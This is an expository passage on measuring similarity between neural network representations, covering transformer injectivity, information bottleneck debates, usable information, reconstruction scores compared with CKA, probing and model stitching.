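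The third step of the proof shows that training does not undo this. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. If L is θ²/2, a step size of 0.5 halves θ, which shrinks every interval but never reduces one to a point. A step size of 1 sends every starting value to 0, so if prompts collided at 0, every training run would end at a collision. The proof must rule this out for a transformer's loss. The determinant of the step's derivative matrix is also analytic, and it is nonzero for at least one setting of the weights, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else, the step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto the set where prompts collide.

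Developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and often limit the size of each update. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but the proof does not cover hard limits on updates or low-precision arithmetic. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend it from hidden states to the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. A model may answer "yes" to two different questions, but it will almost certainly assign "yes" a slightly different probability for each, and an unlimited observer could use the difference to tell the questions apart.

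### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou's group also looked for collisions in real models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no collisions in any layer of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models they tested, or in the four models below. The table gives the smallest distance between the last-token states of any two prompts.

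| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The group then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, again with no collisions. Even so, the tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since Gemma's vocabulary allows 34 billion pairs of one-token prompts alone.

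A more direct test is to recover the prompt from the states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so Nikolaou and colleagues start with the first token, try candidates until one reproduces the observed state, and then move on to the next. Their method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average, but it needs the states at every position. The last state is enough in principle, but the group leaves an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it alone to future work.

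Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search method on GPT-2's last layer. It exactly recovered 35% of ten-token prompts from a web collection with a small search budget, 66.9% with a medium one, and 97.5% with a large one. The states carried the same information each time, so the differences came from the search budget.

### Trained and random models

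The theorem applies both before and after training. If a trained language model and an untrained one with random weights read the same tokens, an observer with unlimited computing power can work out the prompt from either model's state and then calculate the other model's state. The two states are therefore informationally equivalent. The same is true of a small model and a large one, or a good model and a bad one.

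This odd result comes from the observer's own ability. Suppose the prompts are statements about geography and the task is to say which are true. The untrained model has learned no geography, but an unlimited observer can recover the statement from the model's state and judge it using knowledge that the model would otherwise have had to learn in training.

Total information is still useful for judging whether someone who obtains a model's internal states could learn what a user typed. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies that store or transmit these states should treat them as the user's text for data protection purposes. But total information cannot show what a model has learned about language if a random model gets the same result.

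Networks that discard input can still be told apart from networks that keep it. The coin-toss network that lost its second neuron is not equivalent to the original at any level of precision. A language model that reads only the last 1,000 tokens of a prompt gives the same state to two longer prompts whose last 1,000 tokens match, so it is not equivalent to one that reads both in full. Nikolaou and colleagues also describe collisions that someone could create deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical initial representations.

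It is harder to say how often ordinary layers discard input. A layer that is not invertible may still separate all the inputs that occur in practice, although Almudévar and Ortega expect such layers to break the equivalence between input and output. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) examined a handwritten-digit classifier with max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. They recorded only whether each neuron's activation was positive, yet nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own pattern in every layer throughout training. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so it can easily give 10,000 images different ones.

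### Finite precision

The theorem assumes that weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited digits, whereas a computer rounds them. Von Strauss proves that if the two closest last-token states are a distance m apart, no two states can collide as long as error moves each by less than m/2. The bound is exact, because errors of m/2 could move the two closest states to the midpoint between them.

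Rounding each of d coordinates to the nearest multiple of δ moves a state by at most δ√d/2, so two distinct states cannot collide if δ is less than m/√d. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the bound is m/64.

Von Strauss tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models with prompts from up to 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at the models' usual 16-bit precision, or when he rounded the stored states to 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. (Nikolaou's group found no collisions after rounding models' weights to 4 bits, but states computed from rounded weights can still take a vast number of values.)

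The 4-bit states no longer carry exactly the same information as the originals, but they come very close. With 100,000 equally likely prompts, 1,713 collisions would lose at most 0.03 of the 16.6 bits needed to identify a prompt. Rounding therefore breaks exact injectivity but does not make total information much better at telling models apart.

### The information bottleneck dispute

For discrete inputs such as prompts, every injective network carries the same amount of information about its input, equal to the input's entropy. For inputs that vary continuously, the amount is usually infinite. If a neuron's activation changes smoothly with the input, each of the activation's infinitely many decimal places narrows down the input further.

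Researchers became widely aware of this problem through a dispute about how networks learn. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported two phases of training in their experiments, in which hidden layers first gained information about the input and then lost some of it. They suggested that this later "compression" is why networks do well on new data. The idea belongs to information bottleneck theory, which holds that a good representation keeps what matters for the task and discards the rest.

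In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with the tanh activation function, which levels off at −1 and 1, but found no compression with ReLU. The network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so identifying one takes 12 bits. As Goldfeld and colleagues point out, a deterministic tanh network keeps all 12 bits for almost any choice of weights, so the true information could not have risen or fallen.

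The change came from the measurement method. To get a finite number that could vary, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided each neuron's range into 30 bins and treated all activations in a bin as identical. A single neuron can reproduce the effect. Suppose its input x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, its output is tanh(wx), and the bins are 0.1 wide.

| Weight w | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 2 | Bits measured with bins | Actual bits |
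|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.99999 | 1 | 2 |

As the weight grows during training, the measured information rises and then falls, although the four outputs always differ from one another. When Saxe's group used bins as fine as the computer's number format allowed, the information stayed near 12 bits in most layers and fell only in the smallest layers nearest the output, late in training. Spacing the bins differently also removed the drop in measured information from most layers.

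### How noise brings distances back

Goldfeld's group made the information finite by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with noise or bins that researchers add only to take a measurement. When the noise is part of the network, the amount of information is a property of the network too. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected a digit classifier, which made about 50 errors on its validation images without noise and 51 with it. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it made 86.

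With noise present, information measures how many activations an observer can tell apart. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of separate clusters, so eight equally likely clusters give about 3 bits. In the small tanh network, information rose as the activations spread out and fell as activations for inputs of the same class bunched together. Constraining the weights to prevent tight clusters eliminated this fall, known as compression, and accuracy on new inputs was 98% instead of 97%. Compression therefore does not seem necessary for good performance.

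The lower bound based on Bhattacharyya coefficients depends explicitly on geometry. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every neuron, the coefficient for two inputs whose activation vectors are a distance D apart is exp(−D²/8σ²). Saxe and colleagues use this bound and an upper bound that has a 2 in place of the 8. The coefficient is an RBF kernel of width 2σ, so the lower bound is calculated from the same pairwise similarities that CKA with that kernel uses before centring.

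The coin-toss networks show how much the noise level matters. Network A records the first toss as 0 or 10 and the second as 0 or 1, network B swaps the scales, and network C has only A's first neuron. The table shows the results when every neuron has independent Gaussian noise.

| Standard deviation of noise | Bits in A | Bits B adds to A | Bits A adds to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
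| 1 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With little noise, A and B are equivalent and C is missing a toss. With more noise, A hardly reveals the second toss, so losing the neuron that encodes it makes little difference, while B supplies most of the information A lacks. The comparison now ranks A and C as more alike than A and B, as CKA does.

This sensitivity to scale has the same drawback as in CKA. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden neuron, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But if the input is a standard normal variable, w₁ starts at 1 and the hidden neuron has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the rescaling reduces the information in that neuron from 3.33 bits to 0.50.

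Noise that researchers add only for the analysis can make information seem to increase from one layer to the next. Suppose a neuron records a coin toss as 0 or 1. With added noise of standard deviation 1, it carries 0.16 bits about the toss. If the next layer multiplies the activation by 10 and the researcher adds fresh noise of the same size to the result, that layer appears to carry a full bit. In a real chain of noisy layers, the first layer's noise would also be multiplied by 10, so the information would not increase.

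When a system has its own noise, as a brain or a variational autoencoder does, researchers can measure the noise level or read it from the model. For an ordinary deterministic network they have to choose a noise level, and the table shows that this choice can determine which networks count as alike. Almudévar and Ortega avoid the choice by limiting what the observer can compute.

### Estimating information from samples

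Even when the information is finite and meaningful, it may be impossible to measure reliably. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that use N samples to produce a lower bound on mutual information. They require the bound to hold with 99% probability whatever the distribution of the data. They prove that, for at least 50 samples, any such method will almost always report a value of at most

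2 ln N + 5

in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. With a million samples, this is 47 bits. A random prompt of 20 tokens from Llama's vocabulary contains about 340 bits, and certifying that much would take around 10⁵⁰ samples.

The proof rests on the birthday paradox, the fact that a sample is likely to contain repeats only if its size is at least comparable to the square root of the number of possibilities. Suppose we draw 1,000 prompts and they are all different. The source might contain unlimited prompts or only 100 million, since 1,000 draws from 100 million would include a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases from the sample, so a cautious estimate of the entropy can't exceed that of 100 million equally likely prompts, about 27 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to cautious estimates of it.

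McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the theory behind MINE, a popular method that trains a neural network to estimate mutual information. Its developers had claimed that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate, but the number in the corrected bound grows exponentially with the range of values the network can output.

The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the data. Goldfeld's group knew the distribution of the noise in their networks, so they could build an estimator with guaranteed accuracy. But the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For a network whose largest hidden layer had ten neurons, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.8 nats would have required 4 billion samples. The group used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the results.

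McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee. They estimate H(X) by training one model to predict X without Z, and H(X|Z) by training another to predict X from Z. They then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but their difference can be higher or lower than the true mutual information. In their experiments on artificial data, the method still did better than existing methods based on lower bounds.

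## Usable information and the choice of observer

McAllester and Stratos calculate the difference between two models' losses, which equals the mutual information only if both models predict as well as possible. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information as such a difference, but restricts the models to a stated set. The amount of information then depends on what the observer can compute, so two networks that carry the same total information can still differ in usable information.

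### Restricting the observer

The functions an observer may use form the predictive family, V. Each function f takes a representation z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to every possible value y of the property Y that the observer is trying to predict. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y)

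H_V(Y) is the lowest loss when the observer sees nothing and must make the same prediction every time. Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. Any prediction the observer could make after seeing a representation must also be available as a fixed prediction. The observer can then always ignore the representation, so usable information is never negative.

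As we saw, a linear decoder cannot compute whether exactly one of two neurons is on. If each neuron is on half the time, independently of the other, the two carry 1 bit about the answer, but the usable information for linear decoders is 0. If the next layer keeps both neurons and adds a third that is on only when the first two are both on, a linear decoder can add the first two and subtract twice the third. The result is 1 if exactly one of the first two is on, and 0 otherwise. The usable information rises to 1 bit, although the new layer has no new information about the input.

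### Encrypted messages

According to the data processing inequality, no computation on a representation can increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show why this property can be unhelpful. Suppose an army intercepts messages that its opponent encrypted with RSA, a common scheme whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computing power, the army could work out the original text from the encrypted text, or the reverse, so both have the same mutual information with the opponent's plans. But a person or a language model can use almost none of the information in the encrypted text until the army decrypts the messages.

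Xu and colleagues compare this to a neural network processing a photograph. No layer can have more mutual information with the photograph's label than the pixels do, but a later layer can have far more usable information about the label.

Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but recovering the message without the private key is believed to take an impractical amount of computation. For an observer with limited time and only the public key, the message therefore provides much usable information about the encrypted text, but the encrypted text provides almost none about the message.

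*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related case, the pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret number into a long string of digits. If the generator is strong, no observer without the secret number can distinguish the string from random digits in a practical amount of time. The paper also discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and its own games. By the usual measures, it gained almost no information.

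Restricting the family also makes information easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, as long as the family is not too complex. For example, suppose the observer is linear with Gaussian errors, and its weights, inputs and targets each have length at most 1. The usable information is then at most 0.5 nats, and with a million samples the error is below about 0.04 nats with 99% probability, however many neurons there are.

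### From prediction loss to explained variance

Usable information takes a familiar form when the target is a list of numbers, such as another network's activations. Suppose the observer predicts a target y with a Gaussian distribution centred on a point μ, with a fixed variance of 1/2 in every direction. In natural units, the loss is

−ln f[z](y) = ‖y − μ‖² + constant

Without a representation, the best choice of μ is the average target, and the average loss is the target's total variance plus the constant. With a representation, the observer can choose a different μ for each input, and the average loss is the remaining squared error plus the same constant. Subtracting the second loss from the first cancels the constant, so the usable information is the variance the observer can explain. If the observer chooses μ by a linear map plus an offset, this is the total variance multiplied by R²,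 the fraction that linear regression explains.

In the earlier example, one network records (10a, b) and the other records only 10a, where a and b are independent bits, each +1 or −1. The first network's neurons have variances of 100 and 1. A linear observer of the second network predicts 10a perfectly and learns nothing about b, so it explains 100 of the 101 units of variance, and R² is 0.99.

The predictive family also includes an assumption about how errors are distributed. If the probability falls off exponentially with distance instead of following a Gaussian, the uncertainty without a representation is the average distance from the best central point rather than the variance.

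### The reconstruction score

Almudévar and Ortega use this idea to turn informational equivalence into a score. Instead of asking whether one representation adds anything to another for an unlimited observer, they consider an observer who has Z₁ and wants to predict Z₂, and calculate how much it would help to see the input X as well:

I_V(X → Z₂ | Z₁) = H_V(Z₂|Z₁) − H_V(Z₂|X, Z₁)

They drop the second term because the input determines Z₂ in a deterministic network. With Gaussian errors, minimising the first term amounts to minimising the squared error of the observer's reconstruction of Z₂. Dividing this error by the variance of Z₂ and subtracting the result from 1 gives

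S_V(Z₁ → Z₂) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error of any function in V) / (total variance of Z₂)

The similarity of the two representations is the lower of the scores for the two directions. Taking the lower score matters when one representation contains the other. For example, we can calculate 10a perfectly from (10a, b), but we cannot recover b from 10a.

The table shows the scores for three pairs of codes, including the earlier two-bit example of (a, b) and ab + 0.1a.

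| Predictive family | (10a, b) and (a, 10b) | (10a, b) and 10a | (a, b) and ab + 0.1a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections with uniform rescaling | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| All linear maps | 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Cubic polynomials | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| All functions | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Linear CKA, for comparison | 0.02 | 0.99995 | 0.007 |

The first pair differs only in the scale of each neuron, which a linear map can correct. In the third pair, a linear observer recovers almost nothing, but an observer that can square ab + 0.1a gets 1.01 + 0.2b, which reveals b. This second observer can then work out a.

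### Why a richer family never lowers the score

Suppose a larger family W contains every function in V. An observer with W can still use the best function in V, so the smallest error under W cannot be greater than under V. The target's variance is the same for both, so the score in each direction stays the same or rises, and so does the lower of the two scores.

Enlarging a family can reduce usable information, because it can also improve the prediction that the observer makes without seeing anything. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the observer may either give both outcomes a probability of 1/2 or be certain of one. Without seeing the coin, the observer's best loss is 1 bit. Seeing the coin reduces the loss to 0, so the coin provides 1 bit of usable information. If we also allow the observer to give heads a probability of 0.9, the loss without seeing the coin falls to 0.47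 bits, and so does the usable information. The reconstruction score avoids this problem because its baseline is always the variance around the average.

A richer family may overfit, so its score can fall on held-out inputs. Held-out inputs are still necessary, because a linear map from a layer with at least as many neurons as inputs can usually reconstruct any target perfectly on the inputs used for fitting. The score can also be negative if the family does not allow the observer to ignore the representation. For example, if the family allows rotations and reflections but no rescaling, the score for (10a, b) and (a, 10b) is −0.60.

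### How closely geometric scores track reconstruction

Almudévar and Ortega tested their framework on 58 trained image classifiers of 14 designs, using six datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They compared fully connected networks only with each other, and convolutional networks only with each other, which gave 12,459 pairs of layers. For every pair, the score was lowest when only rotations and reflections were allowed, higher when uniform rescaling was added, and highest when any linear map with a constant shift was allowed. The theorem guarantees this order if the fitting succeeds, so the result mainly confirms that the fitting succeeded.

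They also proposed that a geometric measure should correlate with the reconstruction score for the transformations that leave the measure unchanged. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling do not change linear CKA or RSA, so the researchers compared each measure with the score for that family. The table gives the R² between each measure and the reconstruction score across pairs of layers.

| Measure | R² with the reconstruction score |
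|---|---|
| CKA | 0.937 |
| RSA | 0.912 |
| SVCCA | 0.650 |

They suggest that SVCCA did worse because it discards small components that the observer can still use for reconstruction.

These figures come only from fully connected networks, which account for 2,205 of the 12,459 pairs. The networks had five designs, with three to six layers each. Almudévar and Ortega left out convolutional networks because CKA and RSA do not depend on where in an image an activation occurs, while the reconstruction maps they used for those networks do. They did not test transformers or language models.

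The pairs are also not independent, because each network appears in many of them. They range from layers at similar depths to layers far apart, and both scores probably fall with distance. A correlation across all these pairs therefore does not show that the scores would agree about two layers at the same depth, which is often the comparison that matters.

### Correlation without identity

The paper's abstract describes CKA and RSA as estimators of usable information "under specific constraints", but its discussion calls them "empirical proxies rather than strict theoretical estimators". The second description is more accurate, because the reconstruction score and CKA have different formulas.

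For two networks of equal width, the reconstruction score for rotations, reflections and rescaling is the square of the normalised Bures similarity (NBS), the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, write this and CKA in the same form:

NBS² = ‖XᵀY‖∗² / (‖XXᵀ‖∗ ‖YYᵀ‖∗)

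CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Here ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The two formulas agree if each network has only one principal component. In simulations with random matrices, CKA and NBS could differ by a factor of two or three. Harvey, Larsen and Williams conclude that researchers should not expect the two measures to behave similarly in practice.

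If two networks each have many principal components of equal variance and share a fraction p of them, CKA is p and the reconstruction score is p². When half the components match, CKA is 0.5 and the reconstruction score is 0.25. Yet if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many pairs of networks, a straight line fitted to the two sets of scores has an R² of 0.94, so an R² this high does not rule out one score being twice the other.

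The gap can be wider when the components are unequal. We saw earlier that two networks have a CKA of 0.98 if they share one component with half of the variance and each spreads the other half over 50 components of its own. Their reconstruction score is 0.25 if only rotations, reflections and rescaling are allowed, and 0.5 if any linear map is allowed. The correlation in Almudévar and Ortega's experiment may be high because of the kinds of layers they tested, for example if most of the variance in those layers lies in a few shared components.

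The transformations a measure ignores do not determine what information it captures. Linear CKA and angular Procrustes distance ignore the same transformations but rank imperfect matches differently. Harvey and colleagues proved an exact link between CKA and linear decoders, but it concerns predicting arbitrary labels from both networks, not reconstructing one network from the other.

### The missing term

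The reconstruction score also differs from the quantity that Almudévar and Ortega set out to measure, because it drops the term H_V(Z₂|X, Z₁). An unlimited observer who sees the input has no uncertainty about Z₂, but a restricted one may. The term vanishes (apart from a constant that cancels) only if the observer can calculate Z₂ from X and Z₁ with a function in V, which in general requires the family V to be able to compute the network's own layers. The comparison with CKA uses the family of rotations and rescaling, which cannot do this for an image classifier that starts from pixels.

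A reconstruction score ignores what the observer could predict with the input as well, so it can give the opposite result to Almudévar and Ortega's definition of similarity. Suppose the input is three independent bits, a, b and c, each +1 or −1. One network records ab and another records bc. A linear observer cannot predict bc from ab, so the reconstruction score is 0. Giving the observer a, b and c as well does not help, because bc is uncorrelated with each of them. The input therefore adds no usable information, and the same is true in the other direction. By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, the networks are perfectly similar for this observer.

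In this example the score gives a more sensible result than the definition, because each network carries a bit that the other lacks. The reconstruction score is therefore best understood as measuring how well one representation predicts another. This is useful, but it estimates usable conditional information only if the family is rich enough.

### What squared error hides

The second column of the earlier table shows a problem that no choice of family can solve. Even when the observer can use any function, (10a, b) and 10a score 0.99, although the second code has lost b completely. If the first network recorded 100a instead of 10a, the score would be 0.9999.

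Squared error therefore favours high-variance directions, though less strongly than CKA does. In the formulas of Kornblith and colleagues, linear regression weights only the target's components by their variance, while CKA weights the components of both networks this way. Losing b lowers the reconstruction score by 0.01 but CKA by only 0.00005.

Cloos and colleagues found this weakness in linear regression when they adjusted random noise to match recordings from monkeys. Even with ridge regression tested on held-out experimental conditions, the adjusted noise scored near 1 at some penalty strengths, although it encoded the monkeys' task less well than the recordings did.

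One remedy is to rescale the target's principal components to equal variance before reconstruction. The score for (10a, b) and 10a then falls to 0.5. But this gives a component that contains only noise as much weight as one that the network uses. The choice between CCA and CKA raises the same problem.

If the researcher knows which property matters, predicting it directly is a better remedy. A linear observer gets 1 bit of usable information about b from (10a, b), and no observer gets any from 10a. Neither value depends on the scale of the neurons, as long as the observer's weights can be any size.

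### Which observer to choose

A natural choice of observer is the part of the network that reads the representation. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) make this choice by giving the probe the same form as the component that would use the information. They compare this approach with three other rules for choosing a probe. One uses linear probes, because a network's final layer is usually linear. Another uses probes as complex as necessary to find all the information, and a third favours simple probes that show how easily a property can be extracted.

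They applied the rule to attention heads, the components of a transformer that combine information from different words. Their probe had the form of an attention head, with new weights trained to predict a sentence's syntax tree, which shows how the words depend on one another. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The table shows how much of this the probe could extract from each model's best layer.

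| Language model | Bits the probe extracted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe did not find most of this information in an untrained model with BERT's design. Measuring total information could not have distinguished the two models, because the words of a sentence can be recovered from either model's representations. A more restricted probe, which treated both words in a pair alike, recovered at best only 23 bits from the trained models. An observer that is too limited can therefore underestimate how much information a component could use.

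But when Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's own attention heads, none produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads may use the syntactic information jointly, or they may not use it at all. *Use and usability* (Lange, Richmond and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a review of how different fields define representation. A representation may carry information, make it usable, or have it used by a later process, and evidence for one of these does not establish the next.

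Researchers can also choose the family of transforms using systems they already regard as alike. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) proposes the smallest family that predicts one animal's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible. Researchers would then use the same family to compare a model with a brain, in both directions.

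They first tried this on copies of an image network trained from different random seeds. Linear maps accurately predicted one copy's activations from another's when the activations were taken before each layer's activation function, but did only moderately well after it. The team therefore built a family of maps that undo the activation function, apply a linear map, and apply the function again. These maps predicted corresponding layers almost as accurately as a seven-layer neural network did. The seven-layer network was worse at telling different layers apart, because it could also predict layers from ones that didn't correspond to them. A much stricter method, which matched individual neurons, was also worse because it often failed to recognise corresponding layers.

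The ranking of the methods was similar for recordings from 31 mice. For human brain scans, ridge regression worked best, perhaps because the scans were too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. The human data also supported testing both directions, because predicting the models from the brain separated the models clearly, while predicting the brain from the models barely distinguished them.

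This method gives a reason for choosing one family over another, but it assumes that differences within the reference group do not matter. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that differences between random seeds may not resemble differences between animals. Seeds can also matter among artificial networks. Fine-tuned BERT models with different seeds performed very differently on misleading sentences, and choosing a family to match those models would mean ignoring some of the differences between them.

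### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of family a "crucial design freedom" because it lets researchers define similarity for their own application. One objection is that it also lets them pick a family that gives the score they want. The scores for (a, b) and ab + 0.1a range from 0.005 to 1 depending on the family, and nothing about the networks determines which score is correct.

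Researchers sometimes want to measure the difference between observers. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied whether sellers' descriptions on the online marketplace Etsy had become more informative to AI systems. They had one language model decide whether to select each product, then trained another to predict those decisions with and without the description. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information in the descriptions rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in what they could use, and a measure defined without an observer could not show this difference between AI systems and people.

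The objection is stronger when a researcher only wants to know whether two networks have similar representations. But CKA also involves a choice of observer. Its formula fixes a penalty on decoder weights and counts every labelling of the inputs equally, and a researcher who uses it accepts both assumptions without having to state them. Naming a predictive family at least opens the assumption to criticism. Choosing the family before seeing the scores would also prevent a researcher from picking the one that gives the preferred result.

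Researchers can report scores for several nested families instead of choosing one. Because a larger family cannot lower the score, seeing where the score rises helps show how the networks differ. In the earlier table, a linear map is enough for the pair that differs only in scale, the pair with ab + 0.1a needs a nonlinear function, and no family is enough for the pair with a missing bit.

With real networks, a score that stops rising is harder to interpret. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that when the family consists of large language models, training may not find the best predictor. A score below 1 may mean that information is missing, or only that training failed to extract it.

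## Information for a task, and what stitching shows

A reconstruction score measures how well one representation predicts everything in another, including features that no later layer uses. Two representations are functionally similar if they support the same task, which is enough for many purposes. Functional similarity always depends on the task. For example, if one network records the results of two coin tosses and another records only the first, they are functionally similar for reporting the first toss but not the second.

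Almudévar and Ortega define the idea with conditional mutual information. If Y is the correct answer to the task, they count Z₁ and Z₂ as functionally similar when

I(Y;Z₂|Z₁) = 0 and I(Y;Z₁|Z₂) = 0

This is their condition for informational equivalence, with the answer Y in place of the input X. Researchers usually test functional similarity by stitching two networks together.

### How stitching works

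Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching to test whether two convolutional networks with different weights capture the same visual information. They noted that an invertible representation can always be mapped to any other representation of the same images, so the interesting question is whether a simple map is enough.

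To stitch two trained networks, a researcher freezes their weights and cuts each at a chosen layer. A small map called the stitcher then connects the lower layers of one network, the sender, to the upper layers of the other, the receiver. The researcher trains only the stitcher, usually to minimise the combined network's error on the task, and tests the result on new inputs. Lenc and Vedaldi called these hybrids "Franken-CNNs" and counted two representations as equivalent if the hybrid performed as well as the original network.

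Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. Let r be the sender's lower layers, h the receiver's upper layers, S the set of allowed stitchers and L the error on the task. Then

stitching penalty = (min over s in S of L(h ∘ s ∘ r)) − L(receiver)

If the receiver has an error rate of 5% with its own lower layers and 8% with the sender's, the penalty is 3 percentage points. That is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9. The penalty can also be negative, which means the receiver makes fewer errors with the sender's layers than with its own.

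The set S of allowed stitchers determines which differences between representations are penalized. Without a stitcher, the hybrid would fail even if the two networks differed only in the order of their neurons. If S contains only rotations and reflections, a stretched copy of a representation may incur a penalty. Bansal and colleagues mostly used linear maps, applied identically to every image position or text token. They also tried retraining all the upper layers, but this could not distinguish a trained sender from one with random weights. With a simple stitcher, random senders had a high penalty, especially when the cut was near the output.

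### Stitching and CKA on the same networks

Bansal and colleagues stitched together image classifiers that differed in starting weights, training method or training resources. Some of the networks that supplied the early layers were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels. The table summarises the results across several architectures and tasks.

| What differed | CKA | Result of stitching |
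|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Varied, sometimes 0 | Up to 3 points more error |
| Supervised or self-supervised training | 0.35 to 0.9 | Up to 5 points more error |
| Amount of data, training time or width | As low as 0 for data and 0.7 for width | The better network's layers improved the weaker one |

CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, so it could not have produced the last result. It can show that two networks differ, but not which has the more useful representation.

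The other disagreements arise partly because a stitcher can discard features the task doesn't need. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and we add 1,000 neurons that output random noise of the same variance. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is √(100/1,100), or about 0.30. A stitcher can give the noise neurons a weight of zero and recover the old layer exactly.

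Stitching works best between networks with similar architectures. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), one linear layer, with or without a constant shift, is often enough to stitch together two networks that share an architecture, even if their training methods differ.

### What the stitcher can do by itself

A stitcher trained on the task's labels may solve part of the task instead of translating between representations. This is clearest at the last hidden layer, where only a linear layer of the receiver remains. A linear stitcher can compute a score for each class from the sender's activations, then output any activations from which the receiver would compute the same scores. A low penalty there shows only that a linear decoder can recover the classes from the sender's activations. Cutting the networks earlier makes the test more demanding because the receiver's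 nonlinear layers must process the stitcher's output.

Another reason for caution is that, in *Model Stitching* (2023), each sender layer stitched well into every receiver layer at a proportionally earlier depth. The researchers had expected it to match only nearby layers. If networks discard detail as they process an image, a late layer should not be able to replace an early one. One explanation the paper considers is that some networks keep most of the detail throughout. Alternatively, the receiver may not need the missing detail, since activations typical of a dog may be enough for it to answer "dog".

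The stitcher's training objective affects how similar two networks appear. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training on the labels, or on the receiver's own outputs, can be too forgiving because the stitcher can exploit quirks in the receiver's decision rule. Training the stitcher to copy the receiver's activations can be too strict because it penalises differences that don't affect later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitcher so that the hybrid reproduces the receiver's internal activations from the stitch up to the layer before the output.

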